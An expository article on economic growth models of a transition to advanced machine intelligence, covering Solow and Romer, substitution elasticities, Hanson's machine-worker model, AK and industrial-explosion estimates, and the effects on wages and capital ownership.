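# Economic growth models of a transition to advanced machine intelligence

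## What a growth model is and what would count as a transition

Economic growth models are sets of equations that describe how the output of a country, or of the world, changes over decades. To build one, an economist lists the inputs to production (usually workers, machines and technology), writes a formula, called a production function, that gives total output from those inputs, and adds a rule for how each input changes from year to year. Much of the field still starts from a model that Robert Solow published in 1956. Since about 2000, some economists have used the same kind of equations to ask what would happen to growth and wages if machines could do most of the work that now needs a person, including research. Machine intelligence here means all such machines, including AI software, robots and emulated brains (software copies of particular human brains).

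### Two steady facts

A growth model should fit the historical record before anyone trusts it about the future, and growth in the richest countries has been surprisingly steady. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2015) reports that inflation-adjusted output per person in the United States rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, a nearly 17-fold increase that averaged about 2 percent a year. Output per person fell by almost a fifth in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 the economy had passed its old peak. Growth was a little slower before 1929 (1.76 percent a year) than between 1929 and 2007 (2.23 percent), but nothing in the series looks like a change of regime.

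The other steady number is the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to wages. In the American data that Jones uses, it averaged 65.8 percent between 1948 and 2000, then fell to 61.3 percent by 2012. Jones leaves open whether the fall was temporary. Economists call the two regularities the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor, who pointed them out in the middle of the twentieth century. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) ask under what conditions AI would end these regularities. One reasonable test of a transition is whether growth rises to a much higher rate and stays there while the labour share falls towards zero.

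This steadiness is surprising given how many major inventions arrived during the period. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reproduces Jones's list of them, which includes electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. None of them visibly changed the long-run growth rate. Perhaps AI will likewise keep growth at 2 percent for another few decades. But every technology on the list left people doing a large part of the work, and a machine that did not would be a different sort of event. A century and a half of American data cannot show how such a machine would affect growth, because the data include no example of one. Growth was also far slower before the nineteenth century, so the 2 percent rate is not fixed.

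### Doubling times and explosive growth

Doubling times show the differences between growth rates more clearly than percentages do. A quantity that grows at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Doubling takes 35 years at 2 percent, 23 years at 3 percent, and a little over 7 years at 10 percent. At 30 percent it takes 2.6 years, and the economy becomes almost 14 times larger in a decade. Historians of growth sometimes use the term "growth mode" for a long period with a roughly constant doubling time, such as the era of farming or that of industry.

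The usual threshold for "explosive growth" is 30 percent a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines the term as growth of gross world product, the total output of all countries, above that rate, which is about ten times the recent one. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a stricter definition, under which world output in a year must exceed 130 percent of its maximum in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 60 and it rose to 90 the next year, the growth rate would be 50 percent, but the growth would not count as explosive. The threshold is a convention, and nothing in the models' equations changes at 30 percent.

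Growth is exponential if its rate is constant and super-exponential if the rate keeps rising. Some super-exponential growth is singular, meaning that the quantity in the equation goes to infinity at a finite date, called the singularity. The table compares three quantities that start at 100 and initially grow at 2 percent a year. In the exponential case, the rate stays at 2 percent. In the middle column, which is super-exponential but not singular, the rate itself rises by 2 percent a year (from 2 percent to 2.04 percent, and so on). In the singular case, the rate is proportional to the quantity, so it doubles when the quantity doubles.

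| Year | Exponential | Super-exponential, no singularity | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) |
| 25 | 165 (2%) | 191 (3.3%) | 200 (4%) |
| 40 | 223 (2%) | 341 (4.5%) | 500 (10%) |
| 49 | 266 (2%) | 528 (5.3%) | 5,000 (100%) |
| 50 | 272 (2%) | 557 (5.4%) | infinite |
| 100 | 739 (2%) | about 59,500 (14.8%) | no value |

For the first 25 years, the two right-hand columns would be hard to tell apart with real data, but by year 49 they are far apart. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers claim that a curve that goes to infinity might fit well for a while, perhaps over a very large range of values, before some limit that the equation omits takes effect.

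"Explosive" and "super-exponential" are therefore independent labels. An economy that grew at a constant 35 percent a year would be explosive but only exponential, while growth in the middle column is super-exponential from the start but takes about 135 years to reach 30 percent. Usage varies, and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use "explosive" for growth that accelerates, whatever its rate.

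### Why saving alone does not keep growth going

The most common production function is the Cobb-Douglas form, Y = A K^α L^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α lies between zero and one. If competition sets wages and profits, α equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, so economists often put it near one third. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but with α at one third, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent. This is because capital has diminishing returns, meaning that each additional machine adds less output than the last if the number of workers stays the same.

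Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), worked out what this implies for an economy that saves a constant fraction of its income and invests it. With wear and tear written out, capital per worker, k, changes each year by

s·f(k) − (n + δ)·k

where s is the saving rate, f(k) is output per worker, n is the growth rate of the workforce and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out. Saving adds to k. Wear takes away from it, and so does the need to equip new workers.

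Suppose the workforce is constant, output per worker is the cube root of capital per worker, and people save 24 percent of output while 6 percent of capital wears out each year. A worker with 1 unit of capital produces 1 unit of output, saves 0.24 and loses 0.06 to wear, so the capital stock grows by 18 percent that year. A worker with 8 units produces only 2. Saving and wear are then both 0.48, so growth stops. If the country doubles its saving rate to 48 percent, growth resumes but stops again when output per worker reaches 2.83, which is 41 percent higher than before. Solow (1987) gave this as a main result in his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*: the permanent growth rate of output per unit of labour does not depend on the saving rate, only on technical progress "in the broadest sense".

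The data agree fairly well. Output per hour in American private business grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013. In Jones's accounting, a rising ratio of capital to output supplied 0.1 points of that, and better education and other changes in the workforce supplied 0.3. He attributes the remaining 2.0 points to technology, but "technology" here is a residual, meaning whatever growth is left after counting everything that can be counted.

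### Ideas and the people who find them

Solow's model leaves technical progress, the rise in A, unexplained. Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this work, explained it by starting from a difference between ideas and objects. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, illustrates the difference with computers. One more computer makes one worker more productive, but the code for the first spreadsheet made any number of workers more productive, because one person's use of it left no less for the others. Economists call such goods nonrival. One of Romer's examples is oral rehydration therapy, a recipe of salts, sugar and water that saves children from dying of diarrhoea. Each child needs a separate packet of salts, but the recipe had to be found only once.

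A firm can double a factory's output by building an identical factory and hiring identical workers, without inventing the product again. Doubling the objects in the production function therefore doubles output, and doubling both the objects and the ideas more than doubles it, a property economists call increasing returns to scale. Income per person then depends on the total stock of ideas, and more researchers produce more ideas. The idea production function is a formula that gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and existing knowledge.

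### How easily one input replaces another

Much of the disagreement about machine intelligence is over the value of one number, the elasticity of substitution. It measures how far firms shift from one input towards another when relative prices change. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to machines and firms respond by using 2 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If every van in a delivery firm needs exactly one driver, the elasticity is zero, and extra vans without drivers deliver nothing. If the vans can drive themselves, a van can replace a driver outright and the elasticity is infinite.

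Most cases lie in between, and a standard formula covers them:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ).

Suppose an economy has one unit each of machines and labour, output is 1, and each input earns half of it. If the number of machines rises a hundredfold and labour stays fixed, the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to 1.98 and could never exceed 2, however many machines were added. Labour receives 99 percent of income because it is the scarce input. With an elasticity of 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), output rises tenfold and labour keeps its half. With an elasticity of 2, output rises about thirtyfold and the labour share falls to 9 percent, but labour's income still rises from 0.5 to 2.75. Wages can therefore rise even when the labour share collapses.

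When the elasticity of substitution is below one, the scarce input is a bottleneck that limits how much the abundant inputs can add to output. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this kind of production function a "weak link" function in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Trammell and Korinek interpret the evidence as showing that the elasticity between capital and labour is one or lower today. The dispute is about whether machine intelligence would raise it above one, and for which tasks.

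### What changes when a machine can be a worker

Solow remarks in a footnote that in this model "capital cannot be used to produce labor". Machine intelligence would overturn this assumption. A society that invests more can have more lorries next year, but not more thirty-year-old engineers. For most of history, extra output did slowly lead to more people, but Davidson recounts that this stopped in the late nineteenth century, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Since then, growth models have mostly treated the size of the workforce as a forecast that the economy does not affect.

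*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) usefully describes the new input as artificial labour. It resembles labour in production because it does tasks that would otherwise need a person, but in every other respect it resembles capital, since firms can build more of it and somebody owns it.

The capital stock of the worker who started with 1 unit grew by 18 percent a year until diminishing returns set in, because the number of workers was fixed. If each new machine also supplies its own labour, doubling the machines doubles output, and the 18 percent growth continues for ever. Economists call this the AK model, in which output is Y = AK and the growth rate is sA − δ, here 0.24 × 1 − 0.06. A higher saving rate then raises growth permanently, unlike in Solow's model.

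Erdil and Besiroglu put rough real-world numbers on the idea. In their version, investment buys digital workers as well as ordinary capital, and technology does not improve. They estimate that each digital worker costs roughly $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and a guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that price, an economy that saved a fifth of its income would grow by about 30 percent a year. The arithmetic is sound, but the assumptions are generous. The software must be as efficient as the brain and able to replace workers in general, including in physical jobs, and the estimate for the brain is uncertain.

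### Production, research and AI itself

People who ask whether AI will transform growth often mean different things. They may mean automating production, so that machines make goods and services, including more machines. They may mean automating research, so that machines find ideas that raise productivity across the economy, in medicine and farming as much as in computing. Or they may mean the improvement of AI itself, which could be rapid in a few laboratories while the rest of the economy changed little.

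In these models, automating production and automating research have different effects. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production is enough, under almost any standard assumptions, to raise growth dramatically and drive down the labour share, even if no machine does research. Automating research while people still do the production work has less certain effects. It might produce faster growth than automated production could, or it might raise the long-run growth rate only moderately.

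When AI improves AI, much depends on whether efficiency or intelligence improves. Ord points out that several recent models track efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do, but leave out intelligence. Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion", meaning more workers of the same ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) formally separates the two. It likens efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers, whereas greater capability adds no researchers but raises the ceiling on what research can achieve.

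Rapid progress in computing has not so far produced similarly rapid growth in national output. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s. Its user is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide which calculation is worth doing.

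## Machines that can replace human labour

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, first written in 1998, the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen to growth and wages if machines could also do the work that computers still need users for, such as deciding which calculations are worth doing. He wanted one model to explain why machines had mostly raised the demand for human labour for about two centuries, and how they could eventually replace most of it, as many computer and robotics researchers expected. Horses had gone through a similar change, becoming more useful as carriages improved and then redundant when cars arrived.

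### Hanson's model

The production function is a Cobb-Douglas one with three inputs:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital (including education and training) and A is the general level of technology. The new part is labour, L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to do a person's job. Because H and U are added together, a machine worker can fully replace a human one. Having more ordinary computers, by contrast, makes each worker more productive.

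People can consume output, turn it into ordinary capital, or use it to buy computers at a price P, which is the same for a unit of M or U. Hanson takes the fall in P as given, along with population growth and general technical progress. He also chooses exponents that add up to less than one, so doubling all the inputs less than doubles output, as if the economy also needed a fixed input, such as land.

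Investors build machine workers when they can make money from them. Somebody who buys a computer gives up interest on the money, and the computer loses value as newer ones get cheaper. If the interest rate is i and computer prices fall at rate p, a computer bought at price P has to earn (i + p)P a year to be worth buying. With interest at 10 percent and prices halving every two years (a p of about 35 percent), a $1,000 computer has to earn about $450 a year. Nobody builds machine workers while wages are too low for them to earn that much. Once wages are high enough, investors build them until the wage equals what an ordinary computer earns, and the two stay equal after that.

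With a constant interest rate, output grows steadily at the rate

g = (a + h·n + c·p) / (1 − β − c)

where a is the growth rate of general technology, n is population growth, h is the exponent on work that only people do, and c is the exponent on work that computers do. Before machine workers appear, h is α and c is γ. Afterwards h is zero and c is α + γ.

Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with the population growing by 1.5 percent a year, technology by 1 percent, and computer prices halving every two years. He considers these values conservative. They give:

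- before: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 percent a year
- after: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 percent a year

Output doubles every 16 years in the first case and every 18 months in the second. (These are continuous rates, so 45 percent compounds to about 57 percent over a calendar year.)

Most of the jump comes from the formula's numerator, which rises fivefold because cheaper computers now help with everything that labour used to do. The denominator roughly halves because the economy can now produce more labour as well as more capital. The result therefore depends heavily on the trend in computer prices. The table applies the same formula to other price trends, keeping the rest of Hanson's values unchanged.

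| Computer prices | Growth before | Growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Fall 8% a year | 3.2% | 14% | 5 years |
| Halve every two years (Hanson) | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| Halve every year | 5.8% | 86% | 10 months |

If computers stopped getting cheaper, an economy full of machine workers would grow no faster than the one Hanson started with. Chip prices have not kept to his trend. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, report that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. Graphics chips, which AI systems use, kept improving for longer. Better software has more than made up the difference so far. The same paper reports that improvements in algorithms between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as a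 22,000-fold increase in computing would have done. Hanson's formula uses the cost of a machine's work, which depends on both chips and software, so 45 percent is not obviously too high, though it does require the decline in cost to last.

Hanson varies other inputs himself. If the exponents are 20 percent larger, and general technology improves more slowly so that earlier growth stays about the same, output doubles in less than six months. People might also insist on human beings for some services, perhaps for the status of having a real person serve them. If such work keeps an exponent of 0.05, output doubles in 27 months instead of 18. To defend such high growth rates, he cites a projection from past growth modes. Its median date for a shift to doubling every year or two was about 2025, but no such shift had occurred by then.

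### Learning by doing, and automation one job at a time

Technology in the basic model improves on its own, however much or little the economy produces. In a variant with learning by doing, A rises with all the output produced so far, to the power φ, and computer prices fall with all the computing capital used so far, to the power ψ. Setting φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89 reproduces the familiar 16-year doubling time. The growth rate becomes

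g = h·n / (1 − β − φ − c/(1 − ψ))

Moving a little work from people to computers now has a large effect, because dividing c by 1 − ψ magnifies any change in c about ninefold. If the human exponent falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the denominator of the growth formula falls from about 0.09 to about 0.006, and output doubles every 13 months. At 0.24 the denominator is negative, so growth has no steady rate and keeps accelerating. In the basic model, a fall from 0.25 to 0.241 only shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 14.

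The exact tipping point is sensitive to ψ, and it is hard to believe that an economy would run away because computers took over one hundredth of production. With ψ at 0.8, the human exponent could fall to about 0.22 before the steady state disappeared, and with ψ at 0.5 it could fall to about 0.14. But in each case the steady state disappears well before people run out of work, so the qualitative result holds even if ψ is considerably off. Hanson nevertheless used the basic model for his main estimates, so that nobody could attribute the dramatic conclusions to a peculiar feature.

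Another oddity of the basic model is that computers remain a small part of the economy until they can do any job. Hanson therefore tries a continuum of jobs, ranked by how large an advantage people have over computers. Computers take over the jobs in order, starting with those where the advantage is smallest. Each job complements all the others, so people in the remaining jobs gain as computers do the other jobs more cheaply. If the human advantage is three times larger at the 75th percentile of jobs than at the 25th, as Hanson supposes, computers could go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent in four years.

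This shift requires output per person to rise ninefold relative to the cost of machine work. It must rise threefold to overcome the larger human advantage, and threefold again because people have crowded into a third as many jobs. Machines become four times cheaper over four years, and Hanson's assumed growth of 22 percent a year in output per person supplies the rest. That growth rate presupposes that the boom has begun, but even at the 2.8 percent per person of his pre-transition economy, the shift would take just under six years. The result is more sensitive to the threefold human advantage, which is only an illustration. If the advantage were a hundred times larger at the 75th percentile instead of three times, the shift would take ten years even with 22 percent growth, and people might keep some tasks much longer than that.

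### Machines that build machines

Growth in Hanson's model depends on computers getting cheaper because his exponents imply a scarce input. Without that input, machines that do all the work can drive growth even if their price stays constant. This is the AK model, in which the growth rate is sA − δ (the saving rate times A, minus the fraction of machines that wears out). Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

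Suppose people save 25 percent of output and 10 percent of machines wear out each year. If A is 1, the economy grows by 15 percent a year and doubles in five years. If A is 4, it grows by 90 percent a year and doubles in 13 months. But if A is 0.5, it grows by only 2.5 percent a year, and if A is below 0.4, machines wear out faster than investment replaces them. Full automation therefore does not guarantee explosive growth. A technical note from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, makes the same point. It says that using machines to produce more machines makes a large take-off possible, but that the size of the take-off depends on A, on investment and on whether land, energy or materials run short.

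If A rises, growth is super-exponential. The number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next. Savers could in principle prevent this by consuming more as they got richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that under the usual assumptions they would not raise their consumption fast enough. The return on saving rises with A, so saving could fall far enough only if people became ever less willing to postpone consumption as they consumed more.

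Automation might not require machines to get cheaper. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, partly inspired by Hanson's paper, a robot that can do any job exists from the start but costs too much. As the economy grows, capital becomes plentiful and labour becomes expensive. If capital earns a third of income, building robots becomes profitable once capital per worker reaches half the price of a robot. If a robot costs $2 million, an economy that starts with $250,000 of capital per worker and increases it by 2 percent a year would begin building robots after about 70 years. On this argument, rapid growth eventually arrives as long as such a machine is possible at some price, though the date could be very far off.

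### Building time, energy and land

In both models, machines come into use as soon as somebody pays for them. Real factories take years to build, and they need steel, which needs ore and electricity. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how much these constraints matter, using American input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder calculates the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output, with labour automated and no other improvement in technology, and then adds complications one by one. The figures below are continuous growth rates for factories that run around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance.

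| Assumptions, added in turn | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labour costs nothing | 85% | 10 months |
| Robots at $30,000 each, plus computing | 79% | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 70% | 1 year |
| Delays of 6 months for buildings, 1 month for equipment | 59% | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 32% | 2.2 years |

Delays lower the growth rate without changing its order of magnitude. Even with two-year delays for buildings, growth would be just under 50 percent a year before allowing for the extra mining and energy costs. Consumption matters more, and its effect depends on how patient people are.

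The start would be slower, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools that build them. According to the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, total output would take about five years to double if investors put 13 percent of national income into the automated sector, and about twelve years if they put in a tenth of one percent. Binder (2026) simulates the economy sector by sector in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* and finds that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. On these estimates, growth would take several years to rise from 4 to 45 percent, instead of jumping suddenly as it does in Hanson's model.

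These are probably the best available estimates of A, but they are averages over broad industries. A single item that is slow to produce, such as the equipment that makes advanced chips, could delay everything else while barely changing the average. The estimates are also based on the assumption that machines can do all physical work. Binder responds to this second problem by arguing that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. The twentyfold figure depends on the freed workers being able to do the remaining task.

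Energy and land could limit growth, because saving cannot produce more sunlight or more of the Earth's surface. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, the share is not noticeably rising, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground. If energy use grew in step with output, it would match that rate after about twelve doublings. This would take more than 400 years at 2 percent growth, but less than 20 years if output doubled every 18 months, unless the economy learned to use much less energy for each unit of output. The limit would not prevent a growth explosion from starting.

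Oil would run short much sooner. Binder calculates that building the capital for an economy four times larger would use up most of the recoverable reserves. Solar power with batteries, at the costs projected for 2030, would cut the 79 percent in the table to 45 percent.

Land also lowers growth before any hard limit is reached. In Trammell and Korinek's version with land, output grows at a/(1 − x), where a is the growth rate of technology and x is the combined share of capital and labour. With land at 5 percent of income, growth is twenty times the rate of technical progress, so 1 percent progress gives 20 percent growth. The unreproducible share of Hanson's economy is much larger, at 23 percent, so he was conservative in this respect. But land's share stays at 5 percent only if its elasticity of substitution with other inputs is one. If the elasticity is below one, land's share would rise,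 and output could eventually grow only as fast as technology reduced the land needed per unit of output. Thompson and colleagues raise the same possibility for scarce materials such as rare earths.

### When wages rise and when they fall

The simplest production function in Trammell and Korinek's review is Y = AK + BL, in which machines and people are perfect substitutes. Suppose machines initially produce as much as people do, and machine output then doubles every five years. The labour share is 50 percent at the start, 20 percent after ten years and 3 percent after 25. The wage stays at B throughout, so the labour share falls only because machine output grows.

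If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for workers, wages rise. The number of workers is fixed, so a huge stock of machines makes whatever is distinctive about people more valuable. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, wages grow half as fast as output. With an elasticity of 10, they grow a tenth as fast, which would still be about 3 percent a year in an economy growing at 30 percent. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with exactly the same skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once there is enough equipment for everybody. If their skills differ, there are gains from trade, and the existing workers' total pay rises even if some occupations lose.

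The labour share does not always have to fall. Machines might be able to build machines while consumer services still need people. If those services combine capital and labour in a Cobb-Douglas production function and capital's exponent is one third, a capital stock that grows by 15 percent a year raises consumption by 5 percent a year, and labour keeps two thirds of the income from consumer services. Trammell and Korinek treat this as an edge case because it requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly one.

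Wages fall only if workers lose something they were using. Suppose capital can go either into robots that produce on their own or into equipment for human workers. When robots improve, investors move capital towards them until both uses earn the same return. If capital's exponent in the human sector's production function is one third and robots become twice as productive, equipment per worker falls by 65 percent and wages by 29 percent. Trammell and Korinek call technology with this effect "labor-depleting". In their example, wages rise only if the productivity of human workers grows more than half as fast as that of robots.

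Wages fall much faster in Hanson's model. Once machines do the marginal work, the wage is (i + p)P, and with a constant interest rate it falls exactly as fast as the price of computers. A job that paid $30 an hour when machines became competitive would pay less than a dollar ten years later. The number of machine workers would double about every ten months while output doubled every 18 months, so output per worker would fall each year.

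Hanson's model applies Thomas Malthus's theory of population to machines. Korinek notes in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* that before industrialisation, land was the bottleneck and society could reproduce labour. Extra output led to more people until income per person fell back to near subsistence. In Hanson's model, investors add machine workers whenever one earns more than it costs, and that cost keeps falling. The cost of sustaining a machine worker could end up well below what a human needs to live.

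The fixed interest rate in Hanson's model accounts for much of the speed at which wages fall, but the fall does not depend on it. The rate is constant only within each phase. If savers discount the future by 5 percent a year and value each percentage gain in consumption equally, the interest rate is 5 points above the growth rate, so it jumps from about 9 percent before the transition to about 50 percent after it. It then stays constant, and wages fall as fast as computer prices. In Trammell and Korinek's robot model, which has no scarce land, cheaper robots also raise the return on capital. If capital's exponent is one third, wages fall only a third as fast as the cost of a robot. With Hanson's price trend, that is about 11 percent a year instead of 29, and fast enough progress in general technology could offset it.

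A taste for human service has a far greater effect. If human-only work keeps its exponent of 0.05, wages equal 5 percent of output per person and rise with output. Workers would first lose four fifths of their share, but output would then grow by 31 percent a year, returning pay to its old level in about five and a half years and raising it further after that. The same 0.05 only lengthens the economy's doubling time from 18 months to 27. The model's growth forecasts are therefore much more robust than its wage forecasts, which switch between rising and falling wages with a small change in what people like to buy.

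Keeping the share at 5 percent is a strong assumption, because people must go on spending a twentieth of their income on human services when an hour of those services costs hundreds of times more, relative to manufactured goods, than it does now. Trammell and Korinek offer some precedent, pointing out that total spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero, although motors replaced both long ago. The work that Korinek suggests might remain human includes childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI.

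Wages may also rise for a long time before they fall. *AGI Scenarios*, by Korinek and Suh, models an economy of many tasks that machines gradually take over. While capital is plentiful and labour is scarce in the remaining tasks, further automation raises wages. Beyond a threshold, people and machines compete for the same tasks at the margin, and wages fall. We could not tell from a century of rising wages under automation whether such a threshold lay ahead.

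### Restrepo's guarantee and its limits

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, the economy uses labour and compute (the total computing power available), and a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as energy and logistics, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality and crafts. Output can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, but it cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work unless the price of that work rises without limit. As compute becomes abundant, machines come to do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may be left to people.

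If all work is of the bottleneck type, output is then proportional to the compute in the economy plus the compute it would take to replace every worker. A person whose most demanding task would occupy ten servers earns the equivalent of the rent on ten servers. Pay for supplementary work is even lower, because otherwise firms would automate it. Output grows as fast as compute, wages settle at a fixed level, and the labour share goes to zero.

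If machines can replace human labour, the labour share cannot exceed people's share of all human and machine computing. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million human minds if software were as efficient as the brain, and that the stock of chips doubles roughly every ten months. At that pace, the chips would match 8 billion people in about eight years. After another eight, people would supply about a thousandth of the total, which would cap the labour share at about 0.1%.

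However, Restrepo proves that total wages in this economy never fall below their level before machine intelligence. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a zone without machine intelligence and produced everything the old way. With constant returns to scale, they would earn their old wages. A competitive economy arranges production efficiently, so their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much.

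Hanson's workers cannot do this because they would also have to take equipment and land into the zone, and they would be competing with the machine economy for both. Restrepo accepts that if other inputs are scarce, the guarantee covers only the sum of wages and the income from those inputs, so it does not protect a worker who owns no land. He expects the damage to be limited, since machines would also help to expand the supply of land and energy.

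Thompson and colleagues, who wrote *Discussion* as a reply to Restrepo, doubt the guarantee for a different reason. The guarantee compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, but today's workers already earn more because of partial automation and could lose some of that gain. They add that wages have historically fallen where machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also object that Restrepo assumes the growth of compute, and they argue that some tasks might need vastly more of it. Their example was ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI score was then 16 percent, though later models have scored far higher. Their point about cost has held up better. They cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, human labour will remain worth employing for decades even if automation gets 50 percent cheaper every year.

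Restrepo finds that workers' wages during the transition depend on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise during the transition. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for algorithms, each new capability spreads immediately. Workers then earn a large premium for the last tasks that machines can't do, and lose it as soon as an algorithm can do them.

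### Who owns the machines

Hanson notes that income per person could rise rapidly even as wages fall, if people kept a constant fraction of all capital. They could own the machines, or lend the money to build machines that own themselves and repay their debts from their wages. In his numerical example, output grows about 43 percent a year faster than the human population, and the income of people who kept their fraction would grow at the same rate as output.

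If capital earns 50 percent a year and the economy grows by 45 percent, a household has to reinvest nine tenths of its return to keep its share of the world's capital. If it spent half its return, its share would halve every three and a half years, although its wealth would still double in under three. When households differ in patience, the patient ones end up with most of the capital, as Hanson discusses in an essay on the supply of capital. A household that starts with nothing and lives on a falling wage can hardly begin to save.

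The distribution of income might in turn affect growth. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes "Robots Are Us", a model by Benzell and colleagues in which collapsing wages reduce saving so much that the capital stock shrinks. Imas adds that output could also fall if most people had no money to spend and the owners of capital already had all they wanted. But Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that wage earners currently save less than people who live on capital, so a shift of income towards owners could speed up capital accumulation. The net effect depends on who holds the capital, because retirees running down their savings would behave very differently from firms competing for market share.

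Restrepo suggests either redistributing the gains through a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its returns. Either would require a willing government. Binder argues that states have listened to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation could make every state like one that lives on oil revenue. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI firms could gain enough political power to change how income is divided. The growth models take property rights as given, even though almost everyone's income would depend on those rights after full automation.

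## Tasks that stay hard to automate

In most of those models, machines can do all or nearly all jobs. Automation so far has been narrower. A combine harvester, for example, threshes grain but does not sell it. Economists describe this gradual automation with task models, in which output requires many tasks and machines take them over one at a time. Tasks that are hard to automate can then hold back the whole economy. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups' growth forecasts to how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

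### Steady growth while machines take over

Joseph Zeira published a simple model of this process in 1998. In the version that Aghion and colleagues present, tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas production function, so the elasticity of substitution between them is one. A worker can do one unit of any task. Once a task can be automated, one unit of capital can do it instead. Total output is again Y = A K^α L^(1−α), but α is now the share of tasks that machines do. In the long run, output per worker grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of A, because some of the extra output is invested in more capital, which raises output further. If A improves by 1 percent a year, output per worker grows by 1.5 percent a year when machines do a third of the tasks and by 3 percent when they do two thirds.

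On this account, two centuries of automation should have raised both growth and capital's share of income, but neither rose much for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that people might invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, which would keep α constant. Aghion and colleagues keep the list of tasks fixed and instead lower the elasticity of substitution between tasks to below one.

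William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of spending, while services with slow productivity growth come to dominate it. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus illustrates it in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) with an economy that produces only information and handicrafts. Suppose people initially spend half their income on each, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and productivity rises by 10 percent a year in information but not at all in handicrafts. Total output at first grows by 5 percent a year. After 48 years, information is a hundred times cheaper, but people spend only 9 percent of their income on it, and growth has fallen below 1 percent.

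Automation can counteract this slowdown by moving tasks out of the slow group. With an elasticity of 0.5, the production function of Aghion and colleagues is

Y = A / [β²/K + (1 − β)²/L]

where β is the fraction of tasks that machines do. Capital's income divided by labour's income equals (β/(1 − β))² × L/K. Automation raises β and so raises capital's share. Investment raises K, which makes the machines' tasks cheaper and lowers capital's share again. If machines do half the tasks and there are three units of capital per worker, capital earns 25 percent of income. If machines then take over another tenth of all tasks, capital's share jumps to 43 percent, but it returns to 25 percent once capital per worker has grown to 6.75 units.

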